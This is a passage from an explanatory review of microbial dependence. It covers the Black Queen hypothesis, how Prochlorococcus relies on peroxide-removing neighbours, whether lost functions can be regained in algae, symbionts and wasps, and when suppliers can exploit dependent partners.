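Very small algae also kept deaths to about 90% on the sunny day. Heat-killed phytoplankton gave no protection, which suggests that the enzymes of living cells provide it.

Neighbouring microbes have to remove hydrogen peroxide quickly to protect *Prochlorococcus*. Twelve hours of exposure to 0.6 micromolar peroxide was enough to kill 99% of the *Prochlorococcus* cells, although cell counts did not show the deaths until later. *Alteromonas* removed much of the peroxide within 12 hours, while *Synechococcus* and the algae took days.

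To estimate which cells remove most of the peroxide in the sea, Calfee and colleagues multiplied the rate at which each kind of cell removes it by that kind's typical density. With 100,000 bacteria like *Alteromonas* in each millilitre, the bacteria would remove nearly 90% of the peroxide. With 10,000, the phytoplankton would remove slightly more than half, but if only a tenth of the phytoplankton have the right enzymes, the bacteria would again remove most of it. Biologists do not yet know how many of the ocean's bacteria can destroy peroxide, so they cannot say which estimate is closest. RNA from sunlit surface water shows that both groups have the relevant genes switched on.

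Some biologists doubt that this sort of help matters much in the open ocean, because the nearest helper may be hundreds of cell diameters away and anything it secretes would be extremely dilute by the time it arrived. This objection is more serious for secreted enzymes and nutrients than for the removal of peroxide.

Lu and colleagues found a possible answer in vesicles, tiny membrane-bound packets that *Alteromonas* releases. They filtered the cells out of *Alteromonas* cultures and concentrated the larger particles and molecules that remained. Thin cultures of *Prochlorococcus* did not grow for 25 days in plain medium, but they grew well when they received this material. Boiling the material removed most of the benefit, which suggests that proteins were responsible. Some of the material stuck to *Prochlorococcus* cells, so vesicles may be able to carry enzymes to distant cells undiluted.

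Vesicles can explain only part of how *Alteromonas* helps *Prochlorococcus*. Purified vesicles made *Prochlorococcus* cultures start growing sooner, but live *Alteromonas* also made them grow faster and survive longer. The cultures reached at least a hundred times the density of *Prochlorococcus* in the sea, so vesicles may matter less there.

Lu and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that vesicles might attach only to certain kinds of cell. The benefit would then be excludable, meaning it could reach some neighbours and not others.

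### Other ways to become dependent

These experiments show that *Prochlorococcus* needs help now, but not why it lost its own defences. A species can also become dependent by gaining a gene. If it gains the ability to live on another species' waste and specialises in it, it will need that species without having lost any function that species performs for it. Hesse and O'Brien warn that genome comparisons often cannot show which happened. The difference matters because a microbe that has lost a gene usually still competes with its helper for food, while one that has started eating its neighbour's waste competes with it less.

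A lineage can both lose genes and acquire them from other organisms. Micrarchaeota, a group of archaea (single-celled organisms), depend on their hosts. Rao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Horizontal gene transfer and gene loss drove the divergent evolution*, attribute this dependence to a combination of the two processes.

Microbes can also lose genes when they have no helper. *Laboratory evolution drives continued genome degradation in the facultative tsetse symbiont* reports an experiment on *Sodalis glossinidius*, a bacterium that normally lives inside tsetse flies. Experimenters grew it alone in the same medium for ten years, or about 10,000 generations. It lost a stretch of about 16,500 DNA letters, and many other genes stopped working. The medium had made these functions unnecessary, and each transfer to fresh medium reduced the population, which gave chance a larger role in its evolution.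 Someone who saw only the genomes from before and after might mistake these losses for Black Queen evolution.

Many natural auxotrophs may have arisen in a similar way. If an amino acid is always available, a mutation that destroys the ability to make it does no harm, so these mutations can build up without giving any advantage. The 2026 *E. coli* team suggest this as one reason auxotrophs are common in nature even though their own mutants did badly. The review *Spatial structure* adds that mutation can wear away weakly selected traits even in extremely large populations, and that chance has more influence when cells compete mainly with their neighbours.

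Zhang and colleagues also cite population size as evidence against selection as the cause of *Prochlorococcus*'s small genome. One of the *Prochlorococcus* groups with the most reduced genomes has an effective population size of about 17 million today, roughly a tenth of the figure for four other marine bacteria with larger genomes. We would expect the opposite if large populations had allowed selection to shrink genomes. However, this compares only a few species, and like their simulations, it is less relevant to *katG*.

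Many dependent microbes do not need a living helper. Researchers have found both auxotrophic and self-sufficient *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, where the mucus is rich in amino acids. Microbes in the gut can take nutrients from their host, and those in soil and water can get them from dead organisms. Losing a function may well be an advantage in these places. But the supply does not run down as self-sufficient cells become rarer, so the limit on this loss in the Black Queen equations would be missing.

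### How common is dependence?

By some estimates, up to 99.9% of bacterial species will not grow under standard laboratory conditions. Some of them do grow near other microbes or their secretions, but many may fail to grow for other reasons, such as the wrong chemical or physical conditions, so the estimate does not show that most bacteria depend on their neighbours.

Genomes also seem to show widespread dependence. For example, between 35% and 60% of the bacterial species in the human gut lack the pathways for making B vitamins. Such estimates can be too high, because some genomes are incomplete and some microbes may make a nutrient through a pathway that biologists have not yet recognised.

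When experimenters grow bacteria together and measure the effects, they usually find that helpful interactions are rare. This method probably underestimates how common such interactions are. It excludes species that can't grow in the laboratory, which are the most likely to need a neighbour, and it usually provides plenty of nutrients, which favours competition. Hesse and O'Brien consider the question unsettled and recommend growing microbes in conditions closer to those in nature.

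Whether bacteria seem to compete or help each other can also depend on what is measured. *Bacteria dialog with Santa Rosalia* contrasts two large experiments. In one, mixtures of species respired less than the same species did separately, and the experimenters concluded that competition was dominant. But respiration includes both the energy cells use for growth and the energy they waste, and cells may waste more without their usual partners. In the other experiment, bacteria grew more slowly without the other members of their natural community, which suggests that those members had been helping them.

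Evidence from cultures sometimes conflicts with evidence from genomes. *Streamlined and Abundant Bacterioplankton Thrive in Functional Cohorts* reports mixed cultures of bacteria from Lake Erken in Sweden. Of the seven types from one group that grew, six belonged to *Nanopelagicus*, so its needs seemed easier to meet than those of its relative *Planktophila*. Yet genomes from Lake Zurich suggest that *Nanopelagicus* can make fewer of the nutrients it needs than *Planktophila* can. The paper offers two possible explanations: *Nanopelagicus* saved resources by losing genes and happened to have suitable partners in the cultures, or the strains in the two lakes have different needs. That may be right, but the hypothesis can then account for bacteria that grow easily as well as those that do not grow at all, which makes growth in culture a weak test of it.

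### How much of the hypothesis is established?

The best-supported finding is that one organism's defences can protect another that has none. Experiments have shown this with several kinds of helper, and killing the helper or putting the peroxide back can remove the protection. The laboratory evidence is also strong that losing a function can speed up growth when its product is plentiful, and that helpers and beneficiaries can coexist for more than a thousand generations. The resulting dependence can be hard to escape. In *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli*, Lindahl, Berruga-Fernández and colleagues (2026) found that new mutations restored independent growth in only 10 of 59 *E. coli* strains that each lacked one gene needed for making amino acids.

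It is less certain that leakage from living neighbours is usually enough to make losing a function worthwhile. The results for amino acids and ammonium suggest that it often is not enough without an additional source. The evidence is stronger for toxin removal, but the main long-term experiments on it used plasmids, which cells lose easily. Schakel and colleagues note that biologists have rarely seen a beneficiary arise on its own and spread over the long term on what a neighbour provides, because most experiments begin with an engineered mutant.

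Most of the experiments also use close relatives, often two strains of the same species. These strains need the same food, so they compete more than different species might, and a product that helps relatives can persist for reasons unrelated to the Black Queen hypothesis. The results may not carry over to natural communities, which may contain hundreds of species that leak different products at different rates.

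Biologists therefore still only infer that the ancestors of *Prochlorococcus* lost *katG* because other organisms were already removing the peroxide. This is plausible, since the protection is real and even a small saving could have let the loss spread through a large population. But biologists cannot observe the loss, and they do not know how much peroxide was in the water at the time or which organisms were removing it. The broader claim that this process produced much of the dependence among microbes in nature is even weaker, because gene gain, drift and nutrients from hosts or dead cells can also produce dependence.

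## Can a lost function be regained?

How easily a dependent microbe can become independent again, if it can at all, depends mainly on whether the gene for the lost function is switched off, broken by a mutation, or missing. These cases can look the same from outside, because in each one the microbe gets the function from its surroundings.

A cell can turn an intact gene back on within its own lifetime through normal gene regulation. A broken gene needs a reverse mutation to undo the damage, which is much less likely once the gene has collected several faults, because each one has to be repaired. If the gene has been deleted, the lineage has to get a new copy from another organism or adapt a different gene to do the job. The ten *E. coli* strains that Lindahl and colleagues saw recover must have evolved some workaround of this kind, since the original gene was missing.

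When a gene is broken or deleted, it is usually the lineage that recovers, not the individual. Most cells stop growing or die when the supply ends, and the few that have regained the function take over. A large population therefore has a better chance of recovering than a small one.

### Animals that stopped making what they ate

In *Ecological interactions drive evolutionary loss of traits*, Ellers, Kiers and colleagues (2012) collected cases from across the living world in which a species lost a trait because its food or a partner supplied what the trait had provided. They call this compensated trait loss and argue that biologists often miss it because nothing seems wrong while the supply lasts. Leaf-cutter ants, for example, have lost genes for making the amino acid arginine, which they get from the fungus they farm.

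Primates, guinea pigs and some bats have separately lost the ability to make vitamin C, probably because their diets contained plenty of it. *Gene expression changes associated with the evolutionary loss of a metabolic trait* attributes the loss in primates to a frameshift, a mutation that makes the cell misread the rest of a gene. Sailors of the 15th to 18th centuries who had no fresh fruit or vegetables got scurvy, because their bodies could not switch the broken gene back on.

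Parasitic wasps seemed to show that a lost trait can return. Their larvae feed on other insects and take over their hosts' fat. Biologists had concluded that the wasps' common ancestor lost the ability to make fat more than 200 million years ago, and that some species later regained it. Ellers and colleagues cited this as evidence that compensated trait loss can be reversed.

Some of the same biologists later revised that conclusion. In *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* (2021), Visser, Alborn and colleagues let sister wasps of the species *Leptopilina heterotoma* develop in either fat or lean fruit flies, then traced labelled atoms from the wasps' food into their fatty acids. The wasps from lean flies generally made fat, while their sisters from fat flies generally did not. The sisters were too closely related for mutations to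 explain this, so the wasps must have been switching the ability on and off. Two essential genes for making fatty acids also appeared intact in four other parasitic insects that were thought to have lost the ability. Some apparent recoveries over millions of years may therefore involve traits that were never lost.

In simulated populations of 10,000, Visser and colleagues found that a switch can survive mutation even if it is rarely used. When the switch was never needed again, it decayed until it was no better than chance. When the need returned every 100 generations on average, the switch got worse at first but was eventually right more than 90% of the time. Even when the need returned only every 1,000 generations, the switch was right more than 75% of the time, because the surviving genetic networks had become less vulnerable to mutation. In the Black Queen equations, rare shortages do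 little to preserve a function. They may do more to preserve one that is switched off, because the organism has already saved most of what it would gain by deleting the gene.

### An alga that came to need vitamin B12

The green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* normally grows without vitamin B12, which only bacteria and archaea make. It has two enzymes for making the amino acid methionine: METH, which requires B12, and METE, which does not. If the alga loses METE, it needs an outside supply of B12.

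In *Fundamental shift in vitamin B12 eco-physiology of a model alga* (2015), Helliwell, Collins and colleagues observed this loss as it happened. They started 46 populations from a single colony and gave half of them plenty of B12. In one of the populations with B12, cells that depended on it appeared within 500 generations. Their share rose from 1.6% to 99.7% in about 300 generations. The team found no dependent cells in the other 45 populations.

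The alga came to depend on B12 because a transposon, a piece of DNA that can move around the genome, had inserted itself into the gene for METE and stopped it from working. With B12 available, the dependent cells grew faster than cells that had later lost the transposon, which suggests that breaking the gene was itself an advantage. The reason is unclear, because the alga already keeps METE almost completely switched off when it has B12.

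When Helliwell and colleagues grew the dependent cells without B12, the cells formed small, weak colonies. Eleven days after plating, darker patches of healthy cells had appeared in some colonies. In these cells, the transposon had jumped out of the gene, leaving it as it was before the insertion. The same thing seems to have happened in liquid medium without B12, where the cultures didn't grow for five days and then grew well. Helliwell and colleagues describe this as a temporary "get out of jail free card", because it works only until the gene suffers further damage.

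One clone could no longer regain the function this way. The transposon had already left, but it left behind nine DNA letters that added three amino acids to an important part of the enzyme, which still did not work. The clone did not grow at all without B12. A reverse mutation would have to remove exactly those nine letters.

The stable clone could, however, live with any of three species of bacteria that make B12. In *Exploring the onset of B12-based mutualisms using a recently evolved Chlamydomonas auxotroph*, Bunbury, Deery and colleagues (2022) found that a dependent strain supported by bacteria still grew more slowly than the ordinary alga, which did not need them.

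A partner can also affect whether an organism regains its independence. When Helliwell and colleagues grew the reversible strain with one of the three bacteria, they detected only algae that had regained METE. With the other two, some algae remained dependent. The team suggests that some bacteria supply the alga better than others. A good supplier could therefore keep dependent cells in the population for longer, giving the broken gene more time to accumulate damage.

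The algae became dependent on B12 in a medium that contained 1,000 nanograms per litre, much more than most natural water contains. When the team repeated part of the experiment at different concentrations, the dependent cells spread at 200 nanograms per litre or more. Some fresh waters contain less than 10, though that figure may understate the supply, because microbes take up B12 as soon as it becomes available and there may be richer patches around bacteria. Still, the experiment tested a generous supply, and even then only one of 23 populations became dependent.

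A small genetic change can sometimes restore a lost function. *Development of a Biotechnology Platform for the Fast-Growing Cyanobacterium Synechococcus* describes a strain of *Synechococcus* that needed vitamin B12, which would make it expensive to grow on an industrial scale. The researchers spread it on plates without the vitamin and picked the colonies that grew best. In the fastest-growing strain, two DNA letters had changed in the region just before the *metE* gene. Such regions often control how active a gene is, so the gene itself was probably usable before the change.

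### Borrowing a gene back

A microbe that has lost a gene may be able to get it back from its relatives. Strains of the same bacterial species often have very different sets of genes. All the genes found across a group of strains make up its pan-genome. According to Fullmer and colleagues, only 6% of the gene families in a sample of 61 *E. coli* genomes were present in every one of them. They also cite an estimate that the pan-genome of *Prochlorococcus* contains about 58,000 genes, while a single cell has only about 2,000.

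Because bacteria exchange genes most often with close relatives, Fullmer and colleagues suggest thinking of the pan-genome as a shared store of genes. A strain often loses a gene that is only occasionally useful and, when conditions change, reacquires it from another strain that kept it. Gene transfer can also restore functions in more complex cells. Helliwell and colleagues cite Hall and Dietrich's work on baker's yeast, some strains of which regained the ability to make the vitamin biotin partly by acquiring genes from other organisms.

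A cell can regain a lost gene from its relatives only if one of them still has it. No known strain of *Prochlorococcus* has *katG*, so a new copy would probably have to come from another kind of microbe. If neighbouring microbes stopped removing peroxide, a cell that acquired the gene would have a large advantage, but it would have to acquire the gene before the rising peroxide killed it.

The pan-genome also makes it harder to tell what a lineage has lost. When biologists reconstruct the genome of an ancient microbe from its living descendants, the result is often larger than the genome of any microbe alive today. Fullmer and colleagues suggest that such a reconstruction may combine genes that were spread across a population. If so, some genes that a modern strain seems to have lost may never have been in its direct ancestors.

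### Why *Buchnera* cannot go back

*Buchnera* is a bacterium that has lived inside aphids for about 150 million years. Aphids feed on plant sap, which is short of essential amino acids, and *Buchnera* makes the missing ones. Aphid mothers pass the bacteria directly to their offspring. This cuts *Buchnera* off from other bacteria, so it has no shared pool of genes from which to regain a lost function.

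It also keeps *Buchnera* populations small, since their effective size depends on the number of aphids, and there are far fewer aphids than there are bacteria in the sea. Harmful mutations can therefore build up through a process called Muller's ratchet:

1. Mutations keep arising, and some cells carry more harmful ones than others.
2. In a small population, all the cells with the fewest harmful mutations may fail to leave descendants, purely by chance.
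3. Bacteria that exchange DNA could recreate the lost version by combining the undamaged parts of two genomes. *Buchnera* cells do not exchange DNA, so only a rare reverse mutation could do this.
4. The best remaining cells now carry at least one more harmful mutation than the best cells did before. They can be lost in the same way, and the damage increases again.

The mutations first make genes work less well and then destroy them. *Extended genomes* explains that over several million years this can leave a symbiont (the partner that lives in the host) unable to move to a new host and perhaps eventually unable to survive.

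Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, call this kind of relationship an evolutionary "rabbit hole" because both partners keep changing in ways that make it harder to leave. As the symbiont deteriorates, selection favours hosts that compensate. Mealybugs and the related psyllids, for example, now have genes for building their bacteria's outer layers. This help allows the symbionts to lose even more of their own genes, which is why they have the smallest genomes of any cells, some with fewer than 150 genes.

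The hosts become more dependent too. Aphids that lose their *Buchnera* produce few or no young even when their food contains enough nutrients. Over 150 million years, aphids have accumulated mutations that interfere with development only when *Buchnera* is absent. Replacing the amino acids that *Buchnera* supplies is therefore no longer enough to make an aphid independent.

A temporary surplus can also cause a permanent loss. Some aphids live in galls, plant growths where the sap is probably richer than usual, and *Buchnera* in some of these aphids has lost the ability to make certain nutrients. If the aphids returned to ordinary plants, they would need those nutrients again, but *Buchnera* would have no way to recover the genes. Bennett and Moran think that losses like this restrict where insects can live and may sometimes drive them to extinction. Heat is another limit, because symbionts'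 damaged proteins are less stable, so temperatures that the insect can survive may kill its bacteria.

When a symbiont loses a function its host needs, the host usually regains it by acquiring another symbiont. The aphid *Cinara cedri* has a second symbiont, *Serratia symbiotica*, which makes several amino acids that its *Buchnera* no longer can. But the aphid needs both, and *Serratia* has begun to lose genes as well. In other insects, the new symbiont has replaced the old one. *Nutrient supplementation by genome-eroded Burkholderia symbionts of scale insects* gives a more recent example and suggests that these helpful bacteria often descend from ones that caused disease. In all these cases the host still depends on a symbiont. A few leafhoppers may have escaped this dependence by changing their diet so that they no longer needed what the symbiont made.

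Isolation seems to matter more than living inside a host. Earthworms pass an ancient symbiont, *Verminephrobacter*, to their young, which can inherit it from both parents. Different strains can therefore end up in the same worm. The bacterium still takes up foreign DNA, and its genome has not shrunk.

*Buchnera* is better evidence about how dependence becomes permanent than about how it begins. It probably lost many of its genes by chance, whereas under the Black Queen hypothesis the loss must be an advantage. Martínez-Cano and colleagues note that selection may also have contributed in the early stages. *Prochlorococcus* is neither rare nor isolated, so we can infer little from *Buchnera* about whether *Prochlorococcus* could regain its lost functions.

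### Can losing a function lead to a new one?

A gene that a cell no longer needs can sometimes evolve to do something else. This usually begins when a cell accidentally makes an extra copy of a gene. One copy keeps doing the original job, which leaves the other free to change. But bacteria with small genomes tend to delete spare copies quickly, so they should have little chance to evolve new functions this way.

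Takeuchi, Fullmer and colleagues (2024), in *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis*, propose that dependence can provide the spare copies. If helpers supply a product, a beneficiary can carry a broken version of the gene without harm. Thousands of these versions may exist in different cells, each free to mutate in a different direction, and one may eventually do something useful. This works only if the beneficiaries have kept the gene in some form, because a deleted gene cannot evolve.

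The team tested the idea in a simulation on a 300-by-300 grid. They represented a gene as four digits, where 0000 made an essential product, 1111 performed a new, useful function, and every other combination did nothing. In one version of the model, cells shared the product with their neighbours. In the other, each cell kept its product, so a new function had to come from an accidental copy. The team measured how long the new gene took to reach more than 99% of cells.

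Sharing made this several times faster when cells lost genes more often than they copied them, as bacteria with small genomes tend to do. Sharing made little difference when copying was common. It still helped when carrying a gene used up resources, even though this favoured beneficiaries that had deleted the gene. New beneficiaries kept arising next to helpers, where the supply was best, and many of them still had the gene.

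The result also depended on how much growth a helper gave up to make the product. In one set of runs, sharing had little effect when helpers gave up 10% of the growth that the product allowed, because there were few beneficiaries. At 30%, beneficiaries were common and their lineages lasted about 6,000 generations on average, so the new function evolved faster. At 50%, it evolved more slowly than without sharing. Beneficiaries spread so aggressively that they wiped out the helpers around them and then died, usually before their broken genes had time to become useful. But sharing still helped at 50% in runs where cells shared over a shorter distance and the new function was slightly more useful.

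The saving from losing *katG* is far below the range where sharing helped in the model. However, the model's helpers and beneficiaries competed within one population, while *Prochlorococcus* gets its protection from other species. This difference could keep beneficiaries common even when they save very little. The model also assumes that a useful new function is only four mutations away, and no experiment has yet shown the process in living cells. Even where the process works, a beneficiary that evolves a new function still needs its helpers, because the new function does not replace the lost one.

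## When can a supplier exploit a partner that depends on it?

A supplier exploits a partner when it uses the partner's dependence to gain at the partner's expense, which usually requires being able to give the partner less. *Prochlorococcus* dies in sunlit water unless other microbes, such as *Alteromonas*, remove the hydrogen peroxide, but those microbes can't exploit this need. *Alteromonas* can't withhold protection from *Prochlorococcus* alone, and a cell that destroyed less peroxide would put itself at risk first.

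*Prochlorococcus* is still vulnerable, since anything that kills the microbes it depends on also harms it. But those microbes gain nothing from that harm, so they are not exploiting it.

### Are the dependent microbes cheating?

If either side exploits the other in this case, the beneficiary exploits the helper. Hesse and O'Brien describe the helper as "stuck" in a role that other lineages escaped first. How much the helper loses depends on the function. It loses nothing if a neighbour eats a waste product that it had to get rid of anyway. Making and secreting an enzyme uses up resources, though the enzyme may still benefit the helper overall.

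Morris and colleagues asked in 2012 whether beneficiaries are "cheaters", a word biologists usually use for mutants that stop contributing to something their group needs and gain at the expense of the others. In the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, for example, cells gather into a structure that spreads spores, and most of them have to become stalk cells, which never divide. Cheating mutants rarely become stalk cells, so they produce more than their share of the spores. As these mutants spread, the whole population can end up making fewer spores.

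A Black Queen beneficiary harms its helper like this only if the same resource limits the growth of both. The beneficiary's extra growth then uses up what the helper needs.

Whether a dependent organism counts as a cheater can change over time. The first *Prochlorococcus* cells to lose *katG* probably competed with relatives that still had it, so it might be fair to call them cheaters. But most of the bacteria that protect *Prochlorococcus* today do not compete with it for carbon or energy.

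Hesse and O'Brien point out that a species that depends on another could eventually outcompete its supplier if the two compete. They think exploitation is less likely if most of the benefit goes to the producer's own relatives. In copper-polluted compost, for example, copper-sensitive species benefited from compounds that another species released, but not enough to grow normally, and they did not end up exploiting the producer.

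Morris and colleagues suggest that helpers at least have "job security", because the community depends on them. The equations support this up to a point, since helpers that become rare tend to recover. But if several species perform the function, the community can lose one of them without much effect. The helpers are then secure as a group, though any one species may have little security.

### Creating a need

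Exploitation is easier to find when one organism lives inside another. In *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, Zachar and Boza (2020) sort the benefits that pass between partners by where they come from. Black Queen helpers provide by-products. Invested benefits come from something the donor does for its partner at some loss to itself, while purloined benefits are those the recipient has evolved to extract. They also describe "addiction", in which dependence keeps two partners together although the exploited one gains nothing measurable.

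In *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, Sullivan (2017) discusses microbes that create a new need in their host. They take over or become part of one of the host's basic processes, which then fails without them.

One example is the small wasp *Asobara tabida*. It carries *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and passes from mothers to their young through the eggs. *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* reports that every wasp tested from 13 populations had the bacterium. Females treated with antibiotics to remove it could not produce mature eggs but were otherwise normal, and treated males were fertile. The same treatment did not affect egg production in a close relative, *Asobara citri*, which does not carry *Wolbachia*. This suggests that the antibiotic itself did not stop egg production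 in *A. tabida*, and that the species has not always needed the bacterium.

The wasps carry three strains of *Wolbachia*. In *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2004) used low doses of antibiotic to remove some strains and leave others. Infected females had about 255 eggs each, while all 78 females cured of all three strains had none. Only one strain was necessary. All eight females that had lost it but kept at least one other were sterile, whereas losing either of the other two made no detectable difference.

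Dedeine and colleagues offer three explanations for how the wasp came to need this strain:

- The bacterium leaves a toxin in the eggs, and only daughters that inherit the bacterium also get the antidote.
- The bacterium took over part of the work of making eggs, and the wasp's own genes for that work decayed.
- The bacterium interfered with egg production, and the wasp evolved to compensate. Its genes now work properly only when the interference is present.

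The second explanation is close to the Black Queen hypothesis, because the wasp loses a function that its partner performs. The third differs because the wasp adapted to a disturbance without losing a function, and removing the disturbance now causes the problem.

Some evidence suggests that *Wolbachia* interferes with the wasp. In *Parasitic inhibition of cell death facilitates symbiosis*, Pannebakker, Loppin and colleagues (2007) found that *Wolbachia* affects the wasp's programmed cell death, the process by which an animal disposes of its own cells. Many disease-causing microbes target this process. The dependence also varies between populations. According to *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, females of a French strain make no eggs when cured of *Wolbachia*, while those of a Canadian strain make a few that abort.

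The wasp's chances of ever escaping depend on which explanation is right. If the bacterium uses a toxin, the wasp could evolve resistance and then live without the bacterium. If the wasp's own genes have changed, the dependence is probably permanent.

A toxin would not explain how the strain first spread, because infected mothers would have some sterile daughters and uninfected mothers would not. Dedeine and colleagues suggest that it may have spread alongside the other two strains. When a male carrying one of these strains mates with a female that doesn't have it, about 78% of their daughters die, so being without the bacteria becomes more harmful to a female as they become more common.

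*Wolbachia* has made the wasp dependent on it, but it has little to gain from harming the wasp further. It reaches the next generation only through the wasp's eggs, so a strain that reduced the number of eggs would also reduce its own chances of being passed on. Pannebakker and colleagues say the relationship moved swiftly from parasitism to mutualism, in which both sides benefit. The relationship may be mutualistic now, but much of what the wasp gains from *Wolbachia* could be relief from a problem that *Wolbachia* caused.

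### The cost of leaving

Some plasmids create a need more directly. They have one gene for a long-lasting toxin and another for an antitoxin that breaks down quickly. As *A mathematician’s guide to plasmids* explains, a cell with the plasmid keeps making both and is unharmed. A daughter cell that doesn't inherit the plasmid can make neither. The antitoxin disappears first, and the remaining toxin attacks the cell.

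In *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems*, Fraikin and Van Melderen (2024) labelled two versions of a plasmid in *E. coli*, one with a toxin–antitoxin pair called *ccd* and one without, and watched the cells under a microscope. In roughly 30,000 cell divisions for each version, cells lost the plasmid with *ccd* 31 times and the plasmid without it 29 times. The toxin therefore did not stop cells from losing the plasmid, but cells that lost the *ccd* version suffered DNA damage. In longer cultures, plasmid-free cells appeared at a rate of 0.09% per generation without *ccd* but were too rare to detect with it.

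The researchers then made whole populations destroy their plasmids. Losing the plasmid without *ccd* had no noticeable effect on survival, but losing the one with *ccd* reduced the number of viable cells by 68%. When they followed individual cells, 46% escaped death by repairing the damage. Six other toxin–antitoxin systems were more lethal than *ccd*.

Biologists have disagreed about whether these systems kill cells. *Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death* argues that the early experiments found little evidence of death at natural levels of toxin. *Plasmid co-infection* says that the toxins generally seem to stop growth reversibly, and that their effect on how well a plasmid persists ranges from 2.5-fold to 100-fold. The 2024 experiments answer much of the first objection, because the toxin came from the plasmid's own genes and the experimenters had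 not artificially boosted it. But the plasmid would benefit even if the toxin only slowed growth, because cells that kept the plasmid would outgrow those that lost it.

The bacterium needs the plasmid's antitoxin only because the plasmid also makes the toxin. It has lost no function of its own, and a cell that survives losing the plasmid can live without it. By contrast, a wasp whose own genes have changed would remain sterile however long it survived without *Wolbachia*. A dependent partner may therefore stay because it can't manage alone or because the act of leaving would harm it, and the two cases call for different remedies.

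### Controlling the exchange

*Paramecium bursaria* is a single-celled freshwater organism that keeps *Chlorella* algae inside it. The algae give their host sugar and oxygen, and the host gives them nitrogen. Because both partners can also live alone, Lowe, Minter and colleagues could test whether each benefits from this exchange. In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (2016), they grew the partners together and separately, at light levels from darkness to bright light.

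The algae's effect on their hosts depended on the light. In the dark, hosts with algae died faster than they multiplied. At intermediate light, having algae made little difference. In the brightest light, hosts with algae grew about five times as fast as hosts without them when other food was scarce, and about twice as fast when it was plentiful.

The algae did worst from the arrangement in the brightest light, when their hosts did best. Algae inside hosts were least numerous then, but free algae became more numerous as the light increased, so too much light could not explain the decline. Lowe and colleagues think the hosts were limiting the number of algae, since each alga produces more sugar in bright light and a host therefore needs fewer. The algae also photosynthesised less efficiently inside hosts, which suggests that the hosts were restricting their nitrogen, although nobody could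 directly measure the nitrogen passing between them.

Some algae escaped their hosts and lived freely in the surrounding water, but only at lower light levels, where the hosts gained nothing from having them. None did so in the brightest light, where the algae had the most to gain by leaving. The partnership did not benefit both sides under any of the conditions tested. Lowe and colleagues note that algae in the wild may gain protection from predators or parasites, which the experiment did not include.

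Other work also suggests that the host has more power than its algae. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* cites an estimate that the algae release 57% of the carbon they fix to the host. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* found that the host continuously digests some of its algae, even when it has other food and the algae are supplying it with sugar. It digests more of them when starving or in the dark.

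Here the exploited partner, the alga, seems to be less dependent than its host. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, concluded that the host is more likely than the alga to evolve dependence. Lowe and colleagues argue that this kind of conflict favours partners that keep the ability to live alone. The alga has kept that ability, but it helps little while the host prevents the alga from leaving. An outside option, meaning the best a partner could do if it left, protects the partner only if it can leave.

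In *Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual* (2017), the biologists Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argue that their colleagues are too quick to assume that both sides benefit when one organism lives inside another. In many of these relationships, they argue, one partner is better understood as using the other. Mitochondria, which supply energy to most complex cells, may be an example. They descend from free-living bacteria, and Zachar and Boza think the host cell probably added the transporter that carries energy-rich molecules out of them. Bacteria that had evolved to give their energy away would have lost out to those that kept it.

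### What limits exploitation?

Some dependent partners can punish a supplier that performs badly. Soybeans get nitrogen from rhizobia, soil bacteria that live in nodules on their roots. Several strains can live on one plant, so a strain could save energy by leaving the work to the others. In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Toby Kiers and colleagues stopped some rhizobia from supplying the plant by replacing the nitrogen in the air around them with argon. These rhizobia reproduced about half as much as those that could still supply nitrogen. The plant seems to have reduced their oxygen supply.

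Sanctions of this kind work only if the plant can treat good and bad suppliers differently, which is easier when they are in separate nodules. Zachar and Boza describe this separation as a precondition for rewarding or punishing partners after they have moved in. They also note that a poor partner is often better than none, so dropping one without a replacement can leave the host worse off. The rhizobia in the soybean experiment supplied almost no nitrogen, so we can't infer from the result how well a plant would detect a supplier that was getting slightly worse.

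A supplier may also avoid exploiting a partner because it needs that partner. Roberta Fisher and colleagues compared 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria in *The evolution of host–symbiont dependence* (2017). Hosts suffered most from losing bacteria that provided nutrients and passed from parent to offspring. Inherited bacteria do well only if their host reproduces, so the most dependent hosts tend to have suppliers that also depend on them. But this is a correlation among surviving partnerships. Hosts that came to depend on more harmful bacteria may have died out and so be missing from the data.

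An experiment with *E. coli* shows how a shared stake can change what a supplier does. In *Reciprocal Fitness Feedbacks Promote the Evolution of Mutualistic Cooperation* (2020), Preussger, Giri and colleagues grew a strain that could not make the amino acid tyrosine with one that could not make tryptophan. At first, each barely survived on what leaked from the other. The team maintained 12 mixed populations for 80 days, or fewer than 150 generations.

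In two populations, the bacteria regained the ability to live independently. In the other ten, the strains evolved to produce more of the amino acid that their partner needed, and the cultures became about seven times as dense as they were at first. The extra production impaired the bacteria's own growth. When the team supplied the missing amino acids, nearly all the evolved bacteria grew worse than their ancestors. Strains that had evolved alone, with the amino acid they needed in the medium, produced less than before.

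The cells in the mixed populations had formed clusters, so a cell that fed its neighbours got more back from them. When the team kept cells out of the clusters, producing extra no longer gave them an advantage. So needing the partner was not enough to make a strain produce extra unless the benefit also returned to the cells that did so.

### Power and price

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B is more dependent the more it wants something that A controls, and less dependent the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson defined power as the resistance that A could overcome if it tried, so a supplier can have a lot of power over a partner it has always treated well.

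Emerson's principle that dependence gives the supplier power applies when the benefit is excludable, meaning that the supplier can withhold it. Emerson was writing about people, who can usually refuse one another things. *Alteromonas* does not control who gets the water it cleans, so it has no power over *Prochlorococcus*, however much *Prochlorococcus* depends on it.

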